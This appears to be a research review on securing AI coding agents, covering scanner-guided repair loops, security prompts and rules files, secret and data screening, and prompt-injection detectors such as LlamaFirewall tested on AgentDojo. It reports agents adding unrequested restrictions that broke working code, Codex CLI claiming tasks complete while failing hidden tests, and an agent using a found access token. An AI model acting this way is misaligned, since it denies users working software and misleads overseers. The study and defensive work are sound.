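The methods worked best with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy. The last column of the table shows how much text the model wrote, including discarded drafts, as a multiple of the baseline's 445 tokens per program.

| Method | Works | Judged secure | Works and is secure | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 96.3% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 1 |
| Steering | 82.2% | 77.6% | 64.4% | 1.7 |
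| FDSP | 77.6% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 9.8 |
| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 18.3 |
| Comment | 81.3% | 60.3% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| PromSec | 77.6% | 59.4% | 44.7% | 24.1 |

Steering, FDSP and Self-Refine all significantly increased the share of programs judged secure compared with the baseline, but each also reduced the share that worked. With Steering, the share judged secure rose by 23 percentage points and the share that worked fell by 14. A team with a good test suite would notice most of the broken programs and could ask for another attempt, but a team without one would end up with fewer security flaws and more ordinary bugs.

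Self-Refine came within a percentage point of Steering without using a scanner. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from making the model reconsider its code, and Steering's main advantage is that it does this with few tokens. However, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash writes a RiskyPy program in about two seconds, so stopping to scan after every line adds a lot of time. Steering took 9.6 times as long as the baseline, and FDSP took 8.0 times as long. On the slower 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, Steering took 1.7 times as long as the baseline and FDSP 7.9 times.

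A company could also use the extra tokens to generate several independent versions of the program and keep the best one. Kadam tested this on four models, giving every technique the same number of model calls and choosing among the versions partly by their scanner results. The scan-and-revise loop beat this method only on the number of issues its own analyzer reported. A model acting as judge rated the loop's code lower for every model tested. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming exercises, the share of correct programs was up to 9.94 percentage points lower with the loop than with a single attempt. That loss may be specific to these exercises, which the models had probably seen in training, because no technique significantly changed correctness on newer contest problems.

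Lunghi and colleagues got poor results outside RiskyPy. No method improved significantly on the baseline on SecEvalPlus or BaxBench, and neither Qwen model improved significantly on any benchmark. The reasons differ by benchmark.

### When an alert helps

Scanner feedback can only help a model fix the flaws that the scanner reports. On SecEvalPlus, between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed a security test, depending on the model. Semgrep and Bandit together flagged at most 5.6% of those insecure programs, so even perfect repairs would have left more than 94% of them insecure. Steering raised DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's share of working, secure programs from 31.4% to 34.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

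An alert also has to fit the task. Each BaxBench server runs in a container, a closed environment with its own network, and under the specification it must listen on 0.0.0.0 to accept connections from outside. Semgrep has a rule against this address because it can expose a server by accident. When Steering passed on the alert, the models showed what Lunghi and colleagues call overcompliance. They removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, usually switching to an address that only programs inside the container can reach, despite an instruction in the prompt to put the task first.

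The share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's servers that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0% with Steering and to 2.4% with FDSP. Steering also reduced the share of servers that were successfully attacked from 32.1% to 22.2%. This drop doesn't necessarily mean the servers were more secure, because an attack can't reach a server that accepts no outside connections.

Developers tend to ignore false alarms, but an overcompliant model may rewrite working code to satisfy one. False alarms on working code may be common, since the judge considered between 39% and 52% of the flagged working programs on RiskyPy secure. Lunghi and colleagues therefore recommend removing alerts that conflict with the specification before the model receives them. Models don't change the code after every alert, though. When a rule flagged web requests to addresses chosen while the program runs, which many RiskyPy tasks call for, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash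 kept the flagged behaviour in 53% of cases.

Finally, the model must be able to make the repair. For five Semgrep rules, the next table shows the percentage of cases that Steering repaired minus the percentage in which it broke a working program.

| What the rule flags | Usual repair | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Qwen 72B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python's standard XML parser | Switch to a safer parser | +28 | +3 | −6 |
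| `eval`, which runs text as code | Rewrite the logic around it | +64 | −33 | −32 |
| `pickle`, a data format that can run code when loaded | Change the format | +42 | −21 | −50 |
| Commands passed to the shell as text | Pass a list of arguments | −2 | −4 | −28 |
| A server open to outside connections | None, because the task requires it | −23 | −16 | −26 |

Replacing the XML parser is nearly mechanical, and it is the only repair that helped more than one model. Removing `eval` from a calculator is harder because the model has to write its own code for reading formulas. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash could often do this, but the Qwen models tended to delete the dangerous call without producing a working replacement. A rule's official severity did not predict whether its alerts would help.

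Across all rules and benchmarks, Steering repaired 64 of 354 cases with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and broke 32. With the larger Qwen model, it repaired 15 of 320 and broke 51. These repair counts are minimums, because a case doesn't count as a repair if the program has another flaw or the baseline version was already secure. Some figures in the table are based on very few cases, such as six for `pickle` with the smaller Qwen model. Only 11 of Semgrep's 225 rules interrupted a model.

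It isn't clear what makes DeepSeek-V4.1-flash better at this. The larger Qwen model did little better than the smaller one despite having five times as many parameters, but DeepSeek-V4.1-flash differs from both in age and design as well as size. The wording of the alert may also matter. Livshits describes an experiment by Yan and colleagues in which models that follow instructions well did better when given an explanation of CodeQL's findings instead of the raw messages. Lunghi and colleagues tested models that wrote a single file and could not run it, whereas a current coding agent that runs the project's tests after each repair would probably notice some of the breakage.

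### Grading code with the scanner that guided it

A scan-and-revise loop is designed to run until the scanner raises no more alerts, so counting the alerts that remain is a circular test of the code's security.

Lunghi and colleagues measured how misleading the count can be. On RiskyPy, they compared four scanner-guided methods (Steering, Comment, and FDSP with either Bandit or Semgrep) with the baseline on each of three models. The share of programs that worked and had no alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, by 12 to 48 percentage points. Security improved significantly according to the oracle in only two, both with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. In seven of the other ten, the share of working, secure programs fell below the baseline. With Steering on the larger Qwen model, for example, working programs without alerts rose from 19.2% to 44.3%, while working, secure programs fell from 34.7%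 to 30.6%.

Using a second scanner as the oracle doesn't solve the problem. Semgrep and Bandit have similar rules for the most common patterns in these tasks, so code that passes one usually passes the other.

RiskyPy's own oracle is also imperfect, because it is a model. To test it, two software engineers labelled 50 programs. They agreed with each other on 66% of them, and the oracle's labels matched one engineer's on 74% and the other's on 72%. The oracle is therefore about as consistent as a human expert, but the engineers' disagreement shows how uncertain any label is. With only 73 tasks, the study could also have missed small gains. Neither problem is likely to explain a result of 12 against two.

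Scanners can also rate code secure when it doesn't work. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) re-examined several methods for making models write secure code. Static analyzers rated 65% to 98% of the output secure, but only 3% to 13% both worked and passed every analyzer and test. Part of this gap comes from the stricter standard. But between 37% and 60% of the output didn't work at all, and the scanners were especially likely to rate that code secure.

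### Feedback from running the program

A loop can also use evidence from the running program. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of feedback using CWEval, a benchmark of 119 tasks in five programming languages. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had up to five rounds to improve its code, and hidden tests checked whether the result worked and was secure.

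The FALCON system has a model write inputs that might trigger a flaw, runs the program on them in a sandbox and records what happens. Fixed detectors then check for signs of a violation, such as a secret appearing in the output, and a model decides the unclear cases. If FALCON finds a violation, it returns the input and the recorded behaviour to the coding model.

| Source of feedback | Gain by its own measure | Gain on hidden tests |
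|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | +5.0 points | +6.7 points |
| A model that reads the code | +16.0 points | 0 |
| Tests and expected results written by a model | +11.8 points | −1.7 points |
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |

CodeQL's feedback helped, but the gain of 6.7 points is only about eight tasks. The scanner's own measure did not exaggerate the gain in this case. CodeQL instead reported too little, missing 66% of the insecure cases in a separate test by Le and colleagues.

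The model that read the code was the least reliable guide, since it reported steady progress where the hidden tests showed none. The average change was zero, but results varied widely by language, with a gain of 24 points on Python and a loss of 19 on C++. Le and colleagues argue that a model reading source code has to predict everything the program might do, whereas a model reading a record of one run only has to judge whether that run was safe. When they tested GPT-5.2 on both tasks, it was right 61% of the time on source code and 88% on records.

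FALCON's advantage shrinks on larger projects. On SusVibes, which uses real Python repositories, it raised the share of tasks that passed the security criteria by three to five percentage points on average, depending on the model. GPT-5.4's share rose from 20.3% to 25.3%. FALCON also needs code it can run safely, and it finds a flaw only if one of its inputs triggers it.

### Revisions that make code less secure

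Developers also ask agents to add features, speed code up or tidy it, and each revision can remove a protection. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) had GPT-4o revise each of ten secure C and Java programs ten times in a row, with no scanner or person intervening between rounds. Scanners and manual review found an average of 2.1 vulnerabilities per program in the first round and 6.2 in the last three. Requests for new features led to 158 vulnerabilities, and requests to improve security still led to 38. In one case, GPT-4o removed a bounds check in the first round to meet a request for faster code.

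GPT-4o is an old model, but newer ones show a weaker form of the same effect. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) put 24 small programs through ten rounds of revision in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*. With GPT-4o, 43.7% of the revision histories ended with more Semgrep alerts than they started with. When the researchers counted only serious alerts, the share was 10.5% for GPT-5 Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3.

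Chen and colleagues then rejected any revision that added a Semgrep alert. By Semgrep's count, no program became less secure. But Claude Opus 4.5, acting as reviewer, found new security problems in 20.8% of the revision histories, compared with 12.5% when nothing checked the code. In one example, the model was asked to simplify the code and deleted a function that validated user input. The database query was still safe, so no Semgrep rule matched, but the program had lost a layer of protection.

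Chen and colleagues suggest that a clean scan encourages the model to attempt riskier changes, but their other results make this doubtful. Rejecting revisions that failed the program's tests, without a scanner, gave 22.9%, higher than the scanner alone. Using the tests and the scanner together gave 12.5%, the same as no check. If each figure covers 96 revision histories, the counts are 20 with the scanner alone and 12 with no check, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment is better evidence that a scanner can miss the removal of a safeguard than that scanning makes code worse.

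Revision aimed at security can also help. In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025), five models reviewed and revised their own code three times, and the average share of secure output rose from 70.7% to 79.4%. The first round contributed 6.0 of the 8.7 points and the last only 1.0. A few revisions introduced new flaws. Le and colleagues also found that most of FALCON's gains came in the first two rounds of repair. A limit of two or three rounds would therefore keep most of the benefit and give the model fewer chances to introduce flaws.

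A successful repair doesn't teach the agent to avoid the same flaw later. In *PRECEPT*, Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents, all running the same Qwen model, tasks on which the agents had written working but insecure code. When the agents saw the failing security tests, they repaired the code in 85.7% of cases. In a new session, they wrote code with the same type of weakness 26.7% of the time, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never made the repair. None of the agents had saved a note about the repair, although their memory features were on.

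When the repair was still in the same conversation, the agents repeated the flaw in 13.9% of attempts at a close variant of the task, compared with 36.7% without it. The repair made no measurable difference on other tasks with the same type of weakness. A company that uses a scan-and-revise loop therefore still has to scan every change, however often the agent has already repaired that kind of flaw.

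## Experiments on written security instructions

A company can also give the agent its security rules before it writes any code. If the instruction works, the faulty query in the upload task never appears, and the company has one less flaw to find and repair. Policy usually reaches a model as text in one of three forms:

- **A security sentence in the prompt.** The developer or the coding tool adds a line such as "make sure this is secure" to the task.
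- **A rules file.** The tool loads it at the start of every session, so one text covers every task in the repository. According to CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, rules can also apply to all of a developer's projects, or only to files whose names match a pattern.
- **A packaged set of instructions, often called a skill.** It contains guidance for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts and other resources, and the agent loads it when needed. A package can also sit on a server that picks out the rules relevant to each task.

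In all three forms the text is only advice to the model, so experiments have to show whether it changes the code.

### One sentence in the prompt

Wu and colleagues did not mention security in their original prompts. They then reran four of their six models on all 450 tasks, adding one sentence to each prompt to request code that was also "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Model | Works and is secure, no reminder | Works and is secure, with reminder | Change in share that works |
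|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | −1.5 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | +0.5 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | +2.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | −3.2 points |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, this means about 97 more tasks with code that was both working and secure, and about seven fewer with working code, secure or not. Three of the four models could evidently avoid many flaws that they otherwise wrote.

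The models still failed most tasks, and the gains depended on the type of flaw. With the reminder, the three models that improved wrote working, secure code in about half of the tasks on memory errors, file paths and loading stored objects. They still succeeded in almost none of the tasks on information exposure and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes the server fetch an address the attacker chose. A general reminder doesn't specify which data the agent should withhold or which addresses it should refuse.

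Sun and colleagues, who showed that agents copy flaws from the surrounding code, tested a similar hint: "Make sure to follow best practices for security and avoid common vulnerabilities." In C and C++ projects where similar code was insecure, the hint raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of secure implementations from 42% to 68%. Where the similar code was secure, the share rose from 91% to 100%, so a gap of 32 points remained between the two settings. Code counted as secure if it compiled and resisted one known attack, an easier standard than passing a full set of functional tests.

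Reasonable instructions that don't mention security can still weaken it. When Sun and colleagues told agents to follow the repository's structure and code style, the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's results with secure and insecure surrounding code grew from 49 to 55 points. On web backends, insecure neighbouring applications lowered GLM 5.3's results by 9 points with the same instruction, compared with 4.5 points without it. A warning not to copy bugs from existing code reduced this harm compared with the style instruction, but it also reduced the benefit of secure neighbours. The agents seemed to rely less on existing code in general, instead of picking out the safe parts.

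Endor Labs gives agents a security reminder when it runs SusVibes, so some of the low scores reported earlier came from agents that had received one. Zhao and colleagues, who created SusVibes, kept their own security prompts simple, partly because they thought more elaborate ones might further reduce the share of working code.

### Instructions for particular weaknesses

*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites several studies in which instructions that listed the weaknesses to avoid worked better than general advice. In the most favourable study, Kharma and colleagues combined guidance for each task with universal rules and rules for the programming language, and reported a 94.5% reduction on LLMSecEval, a set of 150 prompts.

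When the prompt listed the weaknesses that BaxBench tests for, the share of Claude Opus 4.5's backends that were both correct and secure rose from 56% to 69%. BaxBench calls this prompt unrealistic because a developer would have to foresee every weakness in the task.

Farinha tried a more realistic version, in which a server compared the task description with a catalogue of security requirements and returned those that seemed to apply. The server had no access to the tests and returned no code. Farinha used it on 28 BaxBench backends and 59 short Python tasks from DualGauge, a benchmark in which a model judges the test results.

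| Benchmark | Result | Without requirements | With requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| DualGauge (59 tasks) | Passes all security tests | 26 | 46 |
| | Passes all functional tests | 25 | 20 |
| | Passes both | 12 | 18 |
| BaxBench (28 tasks) | Works | 26 | 21 |
| | Works and resists every exploit | 17 | 18 |

Security improved clearly on DualGauge. On BaxBench, the share of working backends that resisted every exploit rose from 65% to 86%, but fewer backends worked. The number of programs that were both working and secure did not rise significantly on either benchmark. When a coding agent, rather than a single model call, wrote the BaxBench backends, this number fell slightly, from 16 to 15 in one web framework and from 18 to 16 in another.

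Much of the loss came from code that was stricter than the tests allowed. Six BaxBench backends worked only when written without the requirements. When written with them, four refused an 11-character secret, an unknown field, a short password or a request that didn't state its content type. The other two contained ordinary errors, such as using a library that wasn't installed. A company might want all four refusals in a new service, but they could lock out existing customers if the agent added them to an old one.

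The DualGauge results also help explain why models write some flaws so consistently. The agent failed all nine tests for log injection without the requirements and passed all nine with them. Nearly all models introduce this flaw in other benchmarks as well. Farinha distinguishes between a model that can't implement a protection and one that doesn't recognise that the task needs it. Nine tests are few, but they suggest that log injection results from a failure to recognise the need for protection.

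Farinha wrote the requirements and ran each task once per condition, so an independent test would be valuable. An independent test would also be valuable for Project CodeGuard, a set of security rules that Cisco created and later donated to CoSAI. Cisco ran 2,717 prompts with and without the rules, and static-analysis alerts fell 36% with the rules, from 415 to 264. The test was large, but it measured scanner alerts, which can fall without any gain in real security, as the scan-and-revise experiments showed.

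### A checklist of exact settings

Server configuration suits written instructions because a policy can state the exact setting it requires. In *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code*, Konala, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on Ansible, a tool that configures servers from text files. They first asked each model to write an Ansible role (a reusable set of configuration steps) that installs the web server Tomcat. The prompt did not mention security.

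All 16 roles contained security smells, which are code patterns that suggest a weakness. None of the models used Ansible's encrypted store for passwords, 15 left out error handling, and six did not set file permissions. Six roles also had syntax errors.

For the guided version, Konala and colleagues used benchmarks from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that publishes checklists of secure settings. The 1,696-word Tomcat prompt covered 21 CIS controls and Ansible's best practices. A second prompt, of 873 words, covered seven controls for the database MongoDB. Each requirement began with a label (mandatory, recommended or forbidden), followed by a goal and the step that achieves it. For example, to disable Tomcat's shutdown port, the model had to set the port to −1 in a named file. The prompt ended by telling the model to recheck every requirement.

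Konala and colleagues counted valid code from only four models as compliant. They installed that code on test servers and ran the official CIS assessment tool.

| Model | Tomcat controls met | MongoDB controls met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 95.2% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Pixtral Large | 47.1% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.1% | 85.7% |

Claude Opus 4 missed one of the 21 Tomcat controls. Pixtral Large and Gemini 2.5 Pro met fewer than half, so calling their Tomcat roles "compliant" overstates the result. None of the four models repeated the smells that Konala and colleagues had found by hand in the unguided code. The best human-written roles in Ansible's public library met 23.8% of the Tomcat controls and 42.9% of the MongoDB controls. But the models had the checklist in their prompts, so the comparison doesn't fairly test what people could do with the same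 list.

Konala and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to trouble following many constraints at once. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, scored highest of the 16 models on a benchmark of real software repairs but wrote incomplete code with syntax errors. But six of the 12 models had already made syntax errors in the unguided Tomcat roles, so weak knowledge of Ansible may explain their failures as much as the length of the prompt does.

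All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, and each made one attempt per product, so current models may do much better. Konala and colleagues also report CIS scores only for the guided code, so the size of the improvement in compliance is unknown. The prompt listed exactly what the assessment tool would check. This would inflate the score in a test of general security, but here the checklist is the policy the code must meet, and a company that must pass a CIS audit would want the model to work from the auditor's list.

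### A short rules file and two conflicting rules

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a shorter and more general set of rules, a single 278-word file, on current agents Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. The rules covered familiar points, such as keeping user input out of query text, keeping keys out of source code and hashing passwords. Dhuri published the hypotheses and analysis code before the experiment, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

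The agents worked on small web services for payments, claims, scheduling and access control. Each service had about 60 to 120 lines in its main file, a three-step task, and tests that the agent could not see. Claude Code worked on 20 services and the other agents on about 12. Each agent worked under three conditions: with no file, with the rules file, and with a neutral file of about the same length that contained no checkable rules.

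Dhuri's checkers raised 31 alerts across all three conditions, and all were false alarms. The agents wrote no real bugs of the kinds checked, with or without the rules file, so the experiment can't show whether the file would improve security on tasks where agents do make such mistakes.

The file lowered the average share of hidden tests that the agents' final code passed from 98.2% to 90.9%.

| Agent | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
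|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

Nearly all of the loss came from Codex CLI. The average drop, measured on the same services with and without the file, was 7.7 points, but only 1.3 points excluding Codex CLI.

The cause was an unplanned conflict between two rules. One rule required an idempotency key for any request that a client might send twice. This unique label lets the server recognise a repeated request, so that a customer who clicks "pay" twice pays only once. The other rule told agents to implement exactly what the task asked, and the tasks did not ask for such keys. Codex CLI wrote code that required a key anyway, and the hidden tests failed because they never sent one. The other three agents followed the task.

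Codex CLI's reading was defensible, as Dhuri acknowledges, because the file also told agents to interpret anything ambiguous as strictly as possible. The hidden tests reflect Dhuri's own reading of the tasks. Still, a company would face the same problem if its customers' software didn't send the new key. The behaviour resembles the overcompliance of models that rewrote working code to satisfy a scanner alert contradicting the task.

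In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete and all its own tests passed, but the code failed more than half of the hidden tests. These 11 steps come from only four services, since each step builds on the one before. Each agent also attempted each task only once, so the experiment doesn't show how often Codex CLI would make the same choice again.

For Claude Code, the rules file added three cents to an average cost of 78 cents per three-step task. The neutral file added about the same, so the extra cost came from reading a file rather than from the rules in it. Codex CLI, by contrast, used about 24,000 more tokens per task with the rules file than with the neutral one.

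Dhuri also tested whether the file would keep three of the agents from forbidden actions. The experiment set up four boundaries: an endpoint that refused the agent, a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction and an unapproved package. At the first three, a script error meant that all runs with the rules file and all runs with no file took place behind a gate, a filter that blocked forbidden requests, so the file's own effect there remains untested. In those runs, agents attempted a forbidden request in three of 45 without the file and two of 45 with it, too few to compare, and the gate blocked them all. The package boundary had no gate, but no agent added the package in 15 runs with the rules file or 15 with no file.

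One secondary result does hint that the file had an effect. In one test, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the repository in all five runs without the file. With the file, which forbade this, OpenCode tried only once, and the gate stopped it.

### Why the results differ

An instruction can only prevent flaws that the agent would otherwise write. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, most of the code written without a security reminder was insecure, so a reminder could prevent many flaws. The agents already avoided such flaws in Dhuri's small services, so any effect of the rules file on the rest of the code could only be a drawback. A company can tell which case applies to it by measuring how often its agents break a rule before adding that rule to the file.

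The model must also be able to carry out the instruction. Security experts read 20 failed attempts by each model in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the largest gaps in basic defences, including validation that existed in name only, which may be why the reminder hardly helped it. Kimi K3 instead left out any protection that the specification did not mention. A precise list of requirements might help such a model more than a general reminder, although Wu and colleagues tested neither on Kimi K3.

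More specific rules leave less room for misreading. An agent can set a port to −1 without interpreting anything, but a rule about requests that a client might retry leaves it to decide which requests those are. However, someone has to write the exact rules for every product, and long lists may be harder to follow. Pixtral Large and Gemini 2.5 Pro each met six of the seven MongoDB controls but fewer than half of the 21 for Tomcat, perhaps because the list was longer or because Tomcat is harder to configure. *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (2026) cites a benchmark, SkillsBench, in which the gains from carefully written skills varied by task and field.

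Some of the differences are probably due to chance. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) tested rules files that discouraged defensive checks on 36 C and C++ tasks, using three combinations of agent and model. The change in the share of secure code ranged from −8 to +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. In 30 of 204 comparisons between an attempt with the file and one without, only one attempt was secure. The secure attempt had the file in 15 of those cases and lacked it in the other 15.

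The test was too small to detect a moderate effect, so it doesn't prove that bad instructions are harmless. With one attempt at each of 36 tasks, a change of fewer than six tasks could easily be random. The small changes Farinha found on 28 BaxBench tasks could easily be random too. The gains of 15 to 21 points that Wu and colleagues found on 450 tasks are much harder to explain by chance.

### Which written rules a tool can enforce

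Since an agent may misread or ignore a rule, a company may want the coding tool to enforce it. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) examined how often Claude Code has a built-in control for the security rules developers write. Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files and extracted sentences with words such as "must", "never" and "only". A model classified 870 of these sentences as security rules and compared each with the controls in Claude Code's documentation. A control counted as a match only if it covered the whole rule, including any condition or approval, without blocking many safe actions.

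| Written rule | Built-in match? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never run `npm publish` | Yes | A deny rule can block the command |
| Commit and push only when asked | Yes | Claude Code can ask the user before running the command |
| Run `npm publish` only when cutting a release | No | A deny rule can't tell whether a release is under way |
| Never commit secrets | No | Permission rules match commands and file paths, not the content of a commit |
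| Do not use `eval()` | No | Only a program that reads the code can check this |

The model found a matching control for 16.6% of the rules. Two security practitioners then labelled a sample of 180 sentences without seeing the model's answers, and settled their disagreements. By their strict standard, 4.4% of the rules had a matching control, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6% to 6.7%. The model had often counted a rule as covered because Claude Code could block a command the rule mentioned, even if the rule allowed that command under some conditions. The share is about 4% to 16%, depending mainly on how closely a control has to match the rule.

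These figures cover only the rules that Yan's method found. In a sample of 50 files, it found about two thirds of the rules. Most of the projects were new and little known. Yan did not count hooks, scanners or checks that run outside Claude Code, so a rule without a built-in match may still have protection elsewhere.

A developer can't tell from the wording whether Claude Code could enforce a rule. By the model's count, 23% of the rules with "never" had a matching control, compared with 19% of those with "do not" and 7% of those with "must". "Never run `npm publish`" and "never commit secrets" look equally firm in a rules file, but only the first has a matching control, and Claude Code doesn't indicate this. An administrator still has to set up the deny rule for it separately, because writing the sentence in CLAUDE.md doesn't activate the control.

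To enforce "never commit secrets", a company has to add a secret scanner, for example in a hook that runs before each commit. Enforcing other rules would require information that neither Claude Code nor a code scanner has. One file in Yan's collection had a rule that the agent should delete a team only after all its members had shut down, so a check would have to look up every member's state.

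## Tests of screening for prompts and retrieved content

GitGuardian (2026), a company that sells secret scanners, points out that checks on commits and pull requests can't find an access key sent out in a prompt. Prompt validation runs before those checks and covers both the risk of sensitive material going out and the risk of prompt injections coming in. Different tools handle these two risks, and researchers test the tools separately.

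### Stopping secrets before they reach the model

GitGuardian's *Secret scanning for AI coding tools* (2026) describes a scanner that uses hooks to check prompts, file reads, commands and tool output. If it finds a key in a prompt, it blocks the prompt and identifies the secret to remove. Pattern matching works on this content much as it does on finished code.

According to GitGuardian's *Prevent leaks with AI Hooks*, the scanner can block a key in a prompt, a command or a file about to be read in Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, VS Code and Copilot CLI, but it can withhold a tool's output in only two of them. Withholding output requires a hook that can replace it, which Codex allows for every tool and Claude Code allows for shell commands and file reads. In the other three, the scanner can only notify the developer, so if an agent runs a test that prints a key, the model still receives the key.

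Agents that work on private code are likely to come across secrets such as keys. Briefly's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports that GitGuardian found at least one hard-coded secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. These figures cover stored code, so they indicate how often an agent might encounter a secret, not how many secrets the hooks stop.

### Redacting personal data

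Blocking a whole prompt because of one email address is drastic, so some tools replace the address instead. shim Guard, an early-stage tool for coding agents, swaps it for a placeholder such as `EMAIL_1`. The placeholder still identifies the field as an email address, which is often enough for the model to write the code. In Copilot CLI, shim Guard changes the prompt directly. In Codex CLI and Claude Code, it blocks the prompt and prepares a redacted copy for the developer to resubmit.

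Names, addresses and account details have less regular formats than keys, and whether they are sensitive can depend on the document. Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *RedactionBench*, tested 35 models on 200 documents, of which 85 were code, data files, logs or terminal sessions. Nearly all of those 85 were synthetic, partly because real code and public logs rarely contain anything sensitive. The researchers marked some items, such as access keys, as mandatory to redact and others as dependent on context. They then scored each model as follows:

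*R-Score* = mandatory items covered / (all mandatory items + penalties)

Tools incur penalties for redacting harmless text or only part of a context-dependent item. For example, if a file contains ten mandatory items, a tool that removes eight and also redacts parts of two harmless passages scores 8 / (10 + 2), or 0.67.

Large general-purpose models with file-editing tools had the highest average score, 0.71. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a smaller specialised model, scored 0.58. The score also penalises redacting too much, so 0.71 doesn't mean that 29% of the sensitive items got through. Most of the largest models run on a vendor's servers, so a company using one as a filter would send out the text it wanted to hold back. For a check on the developer's own machine, 0.58 is probably the more realistic figure.

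People also struggle to decide what to redact. When Brynjólfsson and colleagues asked 85 participants to redact parts of the non-technical documents, the participants redacted 89.4% of the mandatory items and left 94.1% of the harmless passages alone. They redacted 47.7% of the context-dependent items, but individual participants ranged from nearly all of them to hardly any. A company therefore has to decide for itself whether, for example, a client's name may appear in a prompt.

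In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) turned the design documents of two workplace applications, for human resources and security staff, into instructions for a model that accepts or rejects each input. GPT-4o classified 73% of the test inputs correctly for the first application and 70% for the second. Kholkar and Ahuja consider this good enough for a first filter that refers unclear cases to a person. However, a developer who sends dozens of prompts a day would soon lose patience with a check that was wrong on more than a quarter of them. The results may not apply to programming, since neither application involved code, GPT-4o is an old model, and the 100 inputs for each application included deliberate attacks.

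### Keeping files out of the model's reach

File exclusion avoids such judgements by listing the files that a coding tool must not use. In GitHub Copilot, administrators set the list. Copilot then makes no suggestions in those files and doesn't use their contents when it answers questions or completes code elsewhere.

This control was slow to reach agents. In spring 2026, GitHub's *Configuring content exclusion for your repository* still listed Copilot CLI, the cloud agent and the editors' agent mode as unsupported. GitHub announced support for the Copilot app and CLI that September in *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026). GitHub also warns that an editor may indirectly pass on information about an excluded file, such as the types the file defines. It says exclusion doesn't cover symbolic links (files that point to other files) or repositories on remote file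 systems.

Exclusion is a fixed rule, so its failures are gaps in coverage that a company can look for in advance. Before GitHub extended the feature, a post on Microsoft Tech Community advised companies not to rely on it and to keep secrets out of the working directory. The reasoning still applies to any agent that runs with a developer's permissions, because the agent may be able to read whatever the developer can.

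### How screens look for prompt injection

Meta's LlamaFirewall combines the two main methods of detecting injections. PromptGuard 2 is a classifier, a small model with 86 million parameters that labels text as benign or malicious. Meta trained it on a large collection of known attacks. LlamaFirewall can run it on a web page before the agent reads the page, and drops the page if the classifier flags it. PromptGuard 2 is fast, but it doesn't take the user's request into account.

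AlignmentCheck is an auditor that uses a large model to compare the agent's reasoning and proposed actions with the user's original request. It stops the agent if they no longer match. In the upload task, editing the endpoint and running its tests would fit the request, but sending the project's keys to an unknown server would not. The auditor can stop a misled agent without recognising the text that misled it, but it needs a clear request for comparison and acts only after the agent has read the text.

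Neither method detects unsafe code from a non-malicious source. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* gives the example of an agent that copies an unsafe database query from a popular web post. The post contains no injection, so PromptGuard 2 has nothing to flag, and Meta relies on CodeShield to catch the query.

### LlamaFirewall's results

Meta tested both detectors on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark that places injected instructions in the data an agent's tools return. It measures how many ordinary tasks the agent completes and how often it carries out the injected instructions. The tasks are mostly office errands, such as finding out how much time the user has to get to a lunch appointment, an example from Stanford AIMS Lab's overview of the benchmark.

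Chennabasappa and colleagues report that the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 17.6% to 1.75% with both of LlamaFirewall's injection detectors on. Vaughan (2026) reports in *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* that the share of tasks completed fell from 47.7% to 42.7%, so the agents lost about one in ten of the tasks they would otherwise have finished. Vaughan credits the drop in successful attacks to all three of LlamaFirewall's scanners, but the third, CodeShield, was not used in that test.

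PromptGuard 2 alone lowered attack success to 7.5%, and AlignmentCheck alone lowered it to 2.9%. Most of the protection could therefore come from AlignmentCheck, an auditor that is slower and costs more to run. Chennabasappa and colleagues also describe AlignmentCheck as still experimental.

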